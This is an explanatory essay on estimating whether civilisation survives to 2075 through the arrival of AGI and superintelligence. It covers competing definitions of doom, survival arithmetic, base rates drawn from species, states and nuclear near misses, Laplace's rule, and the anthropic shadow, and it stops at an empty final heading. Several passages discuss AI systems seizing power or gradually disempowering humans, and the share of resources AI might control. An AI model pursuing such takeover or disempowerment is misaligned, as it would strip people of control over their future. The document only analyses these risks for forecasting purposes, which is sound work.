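# Forecasting whether civilisation survives to 2075 through the arrival of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

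## What is being forecast, and what counts as survival

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning and proving theorems. Several companies are trying to build systems that match people at nearly all such work, and then systems that far surpass them. Some researchers in the field think this could kill everyone, or leave humans alive with no say in what happens next. Others find the idea far-fetched. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found estimates of the danger ranging from 99.99% to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

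A forecast for 2075 estimates how likely it is that human civilisation will still be functioning at the end of that year, 49 years from now. Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence may arrive before then. People who make these forecasts often disagree about AI itself, but they are also often answering different questions. For example, one person may be estimating the chance of extinction and another the chance that humans lose control, without either specifying a date.

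### AGI, superintelligence and the transition

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, covers eight definitions in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that do most economically valuable work. Some surveys ask about machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and a stricter definition requires AI to match the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. The forecast date depends heavily on the definition. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full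 automation of labour was 2116.

The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's scale, which placed frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", short of what most people have meant by the term. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten domains from psychology, and scores two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Yet according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI, because Anthropic's model codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

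Which moment a date refers to also matters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first existence of a capability (probably inside the company that built it), its wide deployment, and its measurable effect on economies or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, so a forecaster who waits for economic change may date the start of the risk too late.

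*Superintelligence* is AI that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The *transition* is the period from the first AGI until superintelligence exists and has a settled place in the world. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a single launch for simplicity, but allows that superintelligence may instead arrive through a long series of incremental advances and deployments. In that case, the transition could take months or decades, and it could still be under way at the end of 2075.

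### Five outcomes behind one word

People in the field share their *P(doom)*, the probability they personally assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method for estimating it, and people include different scenarios under "doom". At least five outcomes are called "doom" or something similar.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use this literal definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that people live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI that wrecked every global institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. Forecasters have also used a looser definition. The tournament described in *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

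In the same tournament, a *global catastrophe* meant an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would be more than 800 million deaths. According to the essay, it is doubtful that any event in recorded history qualifies, because Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over a few decades. Civilisation could still be functioning in 2075 after such an event, with most people alive and the power stations working.

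The *collapse of civilisation* leaves survivors without the industry, organisation and institutions that a global society depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it is permanent. A collapse can last for centuries and still end in recovery, so a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

*Disempowerment* means that humans live on but permanently lose the ability to steer their future. AI systems might seize power suddenly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower route without a takeover. Economies and states have so far needed people to function, which has given people some influence over them. As AI does more of the work, that influence weakens, and economic power helps shape regulation, which brings more economic power. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to machines is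 not disempowerment as long as people can still contest those decisions and take the authority back.

*Existential catastrophe*, the broadest term, covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to define it simply as extinction. Humanity must die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it is premature. And some futures in which many people survive, such as permanent global totalitarian rule, seem about as bad as premature extinction. She suggests counting any event that comes close to being as bad as premature extinction. This definition works only if premature extinction is extremely bad, which she notes some ethical theories dispute.

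Survey questions often combine these outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question often put to AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answers 10% could be assigning nearly all of that to extinction or nearly all of it to disempowerment. Definitions and dates can also account for much of the apparent disagreement about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and worried experts gave 20%, but for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years they gave 30% and 40%.

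### Three awkward cases

*Survival to 2075* means that humanity is not extinct at the end of 2075 and still has a functioning civilisation. A stricter definition also requires that humans still control their future. Three cases are hard to classify under these definitions.

| Case | Extinction | Global catastrophe | Collapse | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Survival to 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
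| People live comfortably under AI rule | No | No | No | Yes, if permanent | Disputed | Yes; no on the strict reading |
| A million survivors without industry | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they never rebuild | No |
| Humans willingly give way to digital descendants | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed | No, unless the descendants count as human |

If AI systems ruled over humans who lived comfortably, with nobody killed and industry still running, two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether civilisation had survived. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assumes that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but grants that this can be questioned. An observer in 2075 could also see who holds power, but not whether humans have lost it for good. Greaves makes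 the same point about a totalitarian takeover, whose victims could not be certain that it would last. The strict reading therefore has to go by who is in control at the end of 2075, and leave permanence to forecasts with longer horizons.

Whether a collapse that leaves one million survivors counts as unrecoverable depends on whether they rebuild. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, posting on the EA Forum as Jhrosenberg, gives the definition of "unrecoverable collapse" from the institute's study: world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million consecutive years, beginning before 2100. Exactly one million people would not meet the population criterion, but they would meet the output criterion unless they produced an average of $1 million each a year. If their descendants rebuilt industry after ten thousand years, the collapse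 would not count as unrecoverable, though civilisation would still have failed to survive to 2075.

Digital descendants are harder to classify. Suppose people choose, over a generation or two, to have digital children or to become digital themselves, until no biological humans remain. This is literally human extinction, but nobody has been harmed. Greaves holds that replacement need not be a catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. She adds that even replacement by AI without feelings might not be a catastrophe if the AI then created many other beings with good lives. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Carlsmith follows, likewise counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to as part of "humanity". Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological extinction as existential in the scenarios they assess, and say that anyone who admits successors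 must define what counts as continuity with them. A rule that counts only biological humans is easier to apply to a dated forecast, since an observer can count living humans but has no agreed test for sentience in a machine. However, this rule would class a voluntary succession as a failure to survive.

### Probability for something that happens once

This century happens only once, so nobody can measure how often civilisation survives to 2075. A probability here is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who gives survival 80% should think $80 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if civilisation survives, which is odds of four to one in favour. The bet is a thought experiment, since nobody could collect after extinction, but it can still expose inconsistent probabilities. Someone who would pay $80 for that ticket and also $30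 for a ticket that pays $100 if civilisation fails would spend $110 to get back $100, whatever happens.

Degrees of belief can also be more or less accurate. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80% of the events to which she gives 80% come true, and likewise for her other numbers. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which weather forecasters get every day. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes its subject as having "slow accuracy feedback", and Sarma and colleagues find a lack of resolved forecasts even on the narrower question of when AGI will arrive. The outcome in 2075 would, by itself, also reveal little about who was more accurate. If civilisation survives, a forecaster who gave survival 99% will have given the actual outcome only 1.65 times the probability (99/60) that a forecaster who said 60% gave it.

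Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has offered figures of his own, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are giving "their gut feeling". Some critics would prefer no number at all. Carlsmith offers a useful interpretation of credences about something as hard to pin down as an existential catastrophe. Someone at 50% thinks there is an even chance that, after six months of thought, they would be more than 90% sure of it.

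### Conditional forecasts

An *unconditional* forecast gives the overall chance that civilisation survives, while a *conditional* forecast gives the chance if something else happens, such as the transition taking place before 2075. People easily confuse the two. Someone who thinks the transition has a 50% chance of happening by 2075, and would carry a 20% risk of disaster, can honestly report the risk from AI as 10% (unconditional) or 20% (conditional).

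Splitting a forecast this way shows where people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics and the worried experts both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed mostly about what would happen next, including how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people. Conditional questions are also more useful to a government. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether any policy would change that chance.

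The forecast's branches have to cover every route to the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total risk into existential outcomes that come with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that come without one. A forecaster who considers only the catastrophes implicitly gives zero probability to a gradual loss of control without one.

### State risk and step risk

The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a distinction that fits this problem well. *State risk* comes from being in a condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, if we can't deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step risk* comes from passing into a new condition, and does not in general depend on how long the passage takes. Long exposure to a state risk is a reason to act soon, whereas delaying a step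 risk may help or hurt.

Bostrom compares the transition to advanced AI to surgery on a heart patient. Without the operation, she faces a small risk of death each day, which accumulates over time (a state risk). The operation carries a much larger, one-time risk (a step risk), but gives her years of better health if it succeeds. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recounts that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

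The two kinds are not always separate. The invention of nuclear weapons was a step that created a danger that has lasted ever since. Superintelligence might also create a new lasting danger, or it might, as Bostrom hopes, remove many of the existing ones.

### The arithmetic of survival

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. If the hazard in year *i* is $h_i$, the chance of getting through that year is $1 - h_i$, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product. For small hazards $1 - h$ is very nearly $e^{-h}$, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So survival over 49 years is

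$$S = e^{-(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{49})}$$

Suppose the background risk, from everything except the transition, is 0.1% a year. Over 49 years the hazards sum to 0.049, so the probability of surviving them is $e^{-0.049}$, or 0.952. Raising 0.999 to the 49th power gives the same answer to three decimal places.

Now add the transition, again with invented numbers. Say it has an 85% chance of happening before the end of 2075, and humanity a 90% chance of surviving it. Then either there is no transition (0.15), or there is one and humanity comes through (0.85 × 0.9):

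$$0.952 \times (0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.9) = 0.871$$

Survival comes to about 87%. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | New value | Survival to 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87% |
| Chance of surviving the transition (90%) | 50% | 55% |
| | 99% | 94% |
| Chance of a transition before 2075 (85%) | 50% | 90% |
| | 100% | 86% |
| Background risk per year (0.1%) | 0.01% | 91% |
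| | 0.5% | 72% |

The forecast depends most on the chance of surviving the transition. Changing that chance by ten percentage points changes the forecast by about eight points, while changing the chance that the transition happens at all by ten points changes it by one. The second effect is small only because the transition is fairly safe in this example. If humanity had just an even chance of surviving it, a ten-point change in its likelihood would change the forecast by nearly five points. Background risk also matters if it is high enough. A single step that humanity has a 10% chance of failing lowers the chance of survival as much as about 105 years of background risk at 0.1% a year.

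The calculation is crude in at least one respect, because it assumes the same background risk every year, whatever AI does. If the transition came at the end of 2040 and success eliminated all other dangers, the result would rise from 87% to about 90%. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow in a world without superintelligence, which would lower the result. The definition of survival makes a bigger difference. A forecaster might give humanity a 90% chance of coming through the transition alive and civilised, but only a 70% chance of doing so while still in control. The result is then 87% if survival doesn't require staying in control, and 71% if it does.

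A second forecaster could also arrive at 87% with the same background risk but a quite different view of AI, giving the transition only a 17% chance of happening before the end of 2075 and humanity only a 50% chance of surviving it. The risk from the transition by then is 0.17 × 0.5, or 0.085, the same as the first forecaster's 0.85 × 0.1. The first forecaster thinks AI will come soon and be fairly safe, while the second thinks it will be much more dangerous but will probably come late. If the horizon were long enough that the transition had certainly happened, their forecasts of survival, ignoring background risk, would be 90% and 50%.

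## Base rates from the history of species, societies and dangerous technologies

The two forecasters who arrived at 87% disagreed about how dangerous the transition would be, and neither had taken a number from data. A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. An insurer who knows only a driver's age can start from the accident rate for drivers of that age. Forecasting survival to 2075 is harder because history contains no human extinction and no superintelligence, so a forecaster has to use other cases, such as species that died out, states that fell and weapons that nearly went off.

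### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humans have survived to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and fossils from Morocco with some more primitive features are about 315,000. If the natural extinction rate is a constant $\mu$ per year, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$, so a high rate would make such long survival very unlikely. Humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000 a year.

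"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit. Multiplying these yearly limits by 49 gives the limits for the period to 2075.

| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit over 49 years |
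|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.35% |
| 200,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 87,000 | 0.056% |
| 315,000 years | One in ten | 1 in 137,000 | 0.036% |
| 2 million years | One in ten | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0056% |

The true rate could be much lower than any of these limits. The histories of other species suggest similar rates. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. That record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One estimate seemed to weaken the argument because it put eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years, which is close to the highest limit. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. Only survivors can examine the record,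 but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged that this survivorship bias probably makes little difference.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. They also cover only extinction, not a collapse that leaves survivors. Still, they help show where a risk must come from. Someone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year is claiming that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870. Air travel and crowded cities may have raised the risk, but the claim needs a separate argument about their effects, because they are too recent for the long record to reflect them.

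### The lifespans of states

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in organisms and failures in machines, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. By comparison, a human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). The pattern in states appeared in two databases, one of 324 states and one of 291 political units, but an earlier study of 42 empires had found no ageing (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

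Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse who worked on that study, has also compiled more than 440 societal lifespans, ranging from four years to more than a thousand. His book *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), quoted in *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), puts the average lifespan at 326 years for states and 155 years for empires covering more than a million square kilometres. In *Cliopatria*, a database of political units since 3400 BCE, most of the nearly 700 large and lasting units similarly survived for a few centuries.

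If the risk were constant, an average life of 326 years would mean a 14% chance of ending within any 49 years, and an average of 155 years would mean 27%. These are the chances that a state ends, which is a different event from civilisation failing by 2075. A state can "end" in these databases when a new elite takes over, even if its farms, towns and language carry on. Even the famous disasters were often less complete than contemporaries thought. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, notes that people went on living in the capital of the Akkadian Empire after a poet had declared it destroyed. When the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, St Jerome wrote that the whole world had perished in one city. Rome's population fell from about a million to about 30,000, but many people moved away after the free grain stopped, and skeletons from across continental Europe show that people grew taller after the empire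 fell.

Some collapses did much more than change the rulers. Archaeological estimates for the end of the Bronze Age suggest Babylonia lost up to 75% of its population and Greece 40 to 60%, though Kemp thinks such figures are probably too high because some of the people counted as dead had migrated. But these collapses were regional. People elsewhere kept their crops, tools and writing, and new states eventually formed.

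Civilisation would fail only if many states failed together. If ten states each had an independent 14% chance of ending, the chance of all ten ending would be about three in a billion. But their risks are not independent, and the lifespans of single states are very weak evidence of how closely modern states are linked. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Covid-19 both crossed borders quickly. In a University of Exeter release, Scheffer argued that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones. Kemp expects a future collapse to be far worse than past ones, because of nuclear weapons and because people now depend much more on their states. Many Somalis may have benefited after 1991 from losing a predatory government, but Danes would not benefit from losing theirs. The record of states is therefore decent evidence that governments will fall before 2075, but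 weak evidence about whether civilisation will.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that could end civilisation and that rival powers built anyway. No state has used one in war in the 81 years since 1945. The method that gave tight limits on the risk of natural extinction gives very loose ones here. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 2.8%, there would have been a one in ten chance of getting through those 81 years without one, and there would be a 75% chance of one by the end of 2075. We would also expect 81 years without nuclear war if the risk were almost zero.

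Researchers study near misses to get more information from the historical record. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails is more worrying than one that drops straight onto tails. His engineering example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Before then, its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on slower aircraft, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The tyre data could have revealed the danger even while Concorde had no fatal accidents.

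*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. In November 1979, for example, the North American air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Lewis and colleagues think luck and individuals who disobeyed protocol did much to prevent nuclear use. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to war, but does not derive a probability from them because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. It cites the security analyst Bruno Tertrais, who argues that nothing since 1945 has come close.

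It is hard to settle how close past crises came to nuclear use, because accounts of the same event can differ. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to launching it. Hellman suggests that, if the first account is right, the chance of the torpedo being used was about 25%. Someone who believes the second would put it near zero.

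Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war over the whole period are high. Hellman's order-of-magnitude estimate is that nuclear deterrence has about a 1% chance of failing each year. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been greater than 50%. At a constant rate, a 50% chance over 66 years is also about 1% a year. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 49 years is 39%.

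But a nuclear war could stay limited and need not end civilisation. If one in ten nuclear wars did end it (an invented proportion), a 39% chance of war would mean about a 4% chance of civilisation ending that way. The proportion causing extinction would be lower still. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 0.1% as an illustration and combine it with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in 1962 were between one in three and even. On those figures, the risk of extinction that year would still have been more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes combined.

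### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the 18th and 19th centuries, devised a rule for turning an unbroken record into a probability. Let $p$ be the unknown chance of disaster in a year. Before looking at the record, treat every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is the *prior*. Each value of $p$ gives $n$ clean years a probability of $(1-p)^n$, so after $n$ clean years the values of $p$ deserve weight in that proportion. Averaging the chance of $m$ more clean years with those weights gives

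$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With 81 years without the event and 49 to go, this is 82/131, or 63%. The next table applies the rule to four records, then makes two seemingly technical changes. One column counts time in decades instead of years. The other replaces Laplace's prior with a common alternative, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1.

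| Record with no disaster | Laplace's rule, in years | Laplace's rule, in decades | Alternative prior, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* (no extinction) | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| About 200 years of industrial society (no global collapse) | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 81 years since 1945 (no nuclear war) | 63% | 65% | 79% |
| 0 years alongside superintelligence | 2% | 17% | 8% |

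The results run from 2% to 99.99%, mostly because the records differ. Someone who sees the years to 2075 as another 49 in the life of an old species will worry less than someone who sees them as the first 49 of something unprecedented. Choosing between those descriptions is the *reference class problem*. Both records are true, since the years after 1945 are also years of *Homo sapiens*, but the earlier 300,000 years contain no trials of a danger that began in 1945. The rows also concern different disasters, and only the first is about extinction.

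The 2% chance of survival in the bottom row comes entirely from the prior, because superintelligence has no disaster-free years to count. Laplace's rule then gives disaster a 50% chance in the first year and, if that year goes well, a one in three chance in the second. Nobody, on reflection, holds that view of a new technology. The chance of survival also rises to 17% if we count in decades, and to 50% if we treat the whole 49 years as one trial. An answer that depends on the unit of time is not evidence about superintelligence. The 2% therefore doesn't support pessimism, and starting from a prior that strongly favours safety doesn't provide evidence for optimism either.

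Laplace's rule also implies that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last, since after $n$ clean years the chance of another $n+1$ is always one half. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes a similar idea called the Lindy effect, in which human ventures such as civilisations become less likely to end as they get older. But the states that Scheffer and colleagues studied became more likely to end as they got older during their first two centuries.

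### Reference classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* systematically collects past frequencies that could serve as starting points for estimating how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources available to humans it would come to control. His extinction figures below cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
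|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

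He gives most weight to the species, then to the known threats. His overall average is about 4% if he takes the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which the largest figures dominate. It is about 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large, if he takes the geometric mean of the odds, which the smallest figures pull down. He describes the work as rough and offers the figures as priors for others to adjust.

The species figure also depends on the choice of reference class. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%. Which of the three figures is relevant depends on whether superhuman AI is more like humans or more like a typical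 clever animal. He quotes an observation by Carlsmith that supports the second comparison: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but have never controlled the fate of mice.

The argument for using species is that most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they ought to hold for intelligent animals too. One objection is that disease, predation and over-harvesting drove many of the animal extinctions and may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff sets this objection aside because all three involve a species using its surroundings without regard to its neighbours. The figures could still be too high, since humans may get to design the AI, whereas animals had no influence over how humans evolved. He has no strong view on whether the figures are too high or too low, but if anything he leans towards too low, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence should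 matter as well as its lead over humans.

Most animal species have also survived human dominance. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports about 543 known vertebrate extinctions since 1900, which is less than 2% of the 29,400 species in the study. The natural rate would produce only about nine extinctions among those species in 150 years. Far more species survived in smaller numbers, on land that humans control. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of human resources that AI would control are 16% to 26%, well above his averages for extinction. These shares are not probabilities of disempowerment, because AI could control resources on people's behalf.

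Encounters between human societies are a closer match in one respect, since both sides could plan and negotiate. European colonisation of the Americas and Australia killed a large part of the indigenous population, much of it through disease, and left most of the survivors without control of their land. Most of these peoples have living descendants. Japan and Ethiopia met the same powers and largely kept their independence. But colonisers needed food, breathable air and often the labour of the people they conquered, and a superintelligence might need none of these. These cases suggest that disempowerment is more common than extinction, but they don't give a frequency that can be confidently applied to AI.

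Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the objection but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise shows what a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his table, only the effect of humans on other animals and the rate of product defects produce figures above 50%, and only at the top of their ranges.

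### Predictions of doom that failed

People have long predicted the end of the world. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected it in October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Since humanity is still here, some sceptics dismiss warnings about AI as more of the same.

Taken at face value, the argument gives a small but nonzero probability. If 100 predictions of extinction have all failed, Laplace's rule gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one is right. After 1,000 failures, the chance is about 0.1%. A 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, so even someone who accepts the argument has a reason to look at the details.

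The record itself is also biased, because nobody would be alive to list a prediction of extinction that came true. Predictions of lesser disasters have done better. Epidemiologists warned of a pandemic for years before Covid-19, and predictions that Rome would fall eventually came true. People also prevented some predicted disasters by heeding the warnings, as when programmers repaired old software before the year 2000.

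Most failed predictions also had no credible mechanism behind them. Miller's, for example, rested on his reading of the Book of Daniel, not on a physical or technical argument. Freitas-Groff's class of threatening inventions is a fairer comparison. His figures correspond to about 81 cases if he counts single inventions, or about seven if he counts broad categories, and none caused extinction. If each invention had carried a 5.5% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all 81 would have been about 1%. With only seven cases, the risk per case could be almost 50% before the chance of survival fell that low. Past inventions are therefore decent evidence against a very high risk from a typical invention, but they can't settle whether a particular invention is typical.

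The failures do support discounting the mere fact that somebody is worried. If people sound alarms about as often when there is no danger as when there is, an alarm carries little information, and the forecaster has to examine the reasons behind it.

Nobody has seen superintelligence arrive, but it still belongs to familiar classes from which a base rate can be drawn, such as new technologies, powerful products and claimed causes of extinction. Every event is new under some description and familiar under another. If superintelligence had no base rate, a high probability of doom would lose support as well as a low one. Human extinction is hard to bring about, partly because people are so widely scattered. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that people can also learn about a threat and respond to it. These are reasons to start with a low probability of extinction,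 but they are weaker reasons to start low for collapse or disempowerment.

### How far to move from a base rate

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust, as Freitas-Groff recounts in defence of his method. Starting with similar cases is taking the *outside view*, and reasoning from the details of the case at hand is taking the *inside view*. Bayes's theorem says how to combine them:

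$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the disaster is coming}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it is not}}$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4%, which is odds of 1 to 24, and then learns something ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. The odds become 10 to 24, or 29%. Another forecaster who starts at 0.03% and accepts the same evidence ends at 0.3%. Both have updated correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about a hundred.

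By the same arithmetic, extreme conclusions require strong evidence. Raising a probability from 4% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 216, and raising it from 0.03% to 90% takes about 30,000. Lowering it from 4% to 0.01% takes evidence more than 400 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. A single argument that seems persuasive but that thoughtful experts reject rarely deserves a ratio above ten. Five such arguments would justify a large move if they were independent, but five versions of the claim that intelligent agents seek power count as little more than one argument.

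A forecaster can also count the same consideration twice. For example, they might choose the species class because superintelligence, like humans and unlike asteroids, could pursue goals, then raise the estimate again for the same reason.

The details of a case should sometimes overwhelm the base rate. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated from well-tested physics that it would not. A count of earlier inventions that had not ignited the atmosphere would have been almost irrelevant. No theory as reliable predicts what a superintelligence would do, so arguments specific to AI should shift a forecast less than that calculation did. A forecaster who starts within Freitas-Groff's range of averages could reasonably raise or lower the odds by up to a factor of ten in response to a strong but disputed argument.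 A much larger change requires evidence that would look very different in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

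## Whether having survived so far is evidence of safety

Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, and the low base rates for natural extinction depend on that record. But nobody could have observed a record that ended in human extinction. If an asteroid had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, no one would be here to study it. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises when people can see evidence only under certain conditions, in this case that they are alive.

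Suppose that 1,000 inhabited planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance in each age of an eruption that kills everyone, and that another 1,000 are safer, with a 10% chance. After one age, people remain on about 500 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones. All of them look back on a history without a deadly eruption, and that history is some evidence that they live on a safer planet, because safer planets were half of the total at the start but are now about 900 of the 1,400 that still have people.

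### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records lead people to underestimate catastrophes that could have killed them. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability $P$ of happening during some stretch of the past, and humanity has a probability $Q$ of surviving it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist now, is

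$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $Q$ is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues put no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the severe and recent catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past. For example, no geologist could discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth in the last million years, even if such asteroids are a real threat.

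The formula also limits the effect, because the true chance can't be more than $1/Q$ times the apparent one. For an event that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, the correction is at most 11%. The problem arises mainly where estimates depend on traces left on Earth, such as those for supervolcanoes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by looking for them directly, and the risk from exploding stars by counting them in other galaxies.

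### Why survival still counts

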